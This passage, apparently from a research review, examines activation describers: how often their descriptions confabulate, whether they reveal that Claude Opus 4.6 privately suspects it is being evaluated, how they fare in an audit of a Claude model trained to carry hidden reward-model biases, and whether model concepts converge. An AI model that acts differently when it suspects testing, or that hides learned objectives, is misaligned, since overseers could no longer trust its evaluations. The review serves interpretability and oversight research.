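Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not require readable text. They first train both models on summaries written by Claude, then add a penalty that keeps the describer close to this starting point. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The starting point therefore seems to be a large part of why the describer writes in English rather than in some private code.

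Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how reliable the descriptions are. In four released systems, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims. The descriptions were still informative enough that a separate language model, given only a description, could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

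In one of their examples, the source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description offers "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". These names are wrong, but they indicate that the text is revealing someone's real name and roughly how that name ends. When Lek and colleagues trained new systems, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful, but both checked claims against the source text, and a claim about what the target infers could be correct even if the text doesn't support it.

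The best evidence that some descriptions reflect more than the text concerns whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions in each transcript and looked for descriptions that mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such descriptions in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model itself never mentioned a test. They found such descriptions in 4% of ordinary coding sessions.

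The rival concept here is that the text looks like a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to reduce the mentions, but that fits both concepts because it changes both the text and what the model is likely to suspect. Changing the activations while keeping the prompts the same separates the concepts better. Adding a direction for "this is a test" increased the mentions, and subtracting it reduced them.

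Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the method to an AI agent that had to discover why a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model had learned from documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some descriptions named the study, but the describer had started as a copy of the odd model, so its own weights contained the same information. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it means that a description naming the study doesn't show that the activation represented it.

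Informative descriptions may not explain behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describers help an AI agent predict the effect of editing a prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated what a short program does in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An agent that could consult a describer predicted such effects no better than one that read only the transcript. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly finds that reconstructing activations better does not necessarily reconstruct behaviour better.

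### Models whose concepts differ from ours

All these experiments involve concepts such as currencies, opinions and lies. People write about these things, so a language model predicts human writing better if it learns to represent them. Finding a direct translator for such concepts is therefore weak evidence that training would find one for a predictor that represents a room as atoms or fields.

Some researchers expect the overlap to last. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues list among the core hypotheses of their field, is that different networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. Wentworth and Lorell similarly expect many systems to settle on natural latents. If this is right, a more capable model should still have a concept of a diamond, because diamonds behave in regular ways that any good predictor has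 to capture.

This is plausible for everyday objects, but much of the present similarity may exist because networks learn from data people produced or selected. Similar concepts also don't guarantee easy translation. When Li and colleagues trained a describer based on Ministral to read activations from Llama, it answered at most 20% of the factual questions correctly, while a describer based on Llama answered 41% to 84% correctly.

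Convergence would also not settle which function a trained readout learns. The secret bit was perfectly decodable from every model in Jayabahu's table, yet some probes still learned the prescribed answer.
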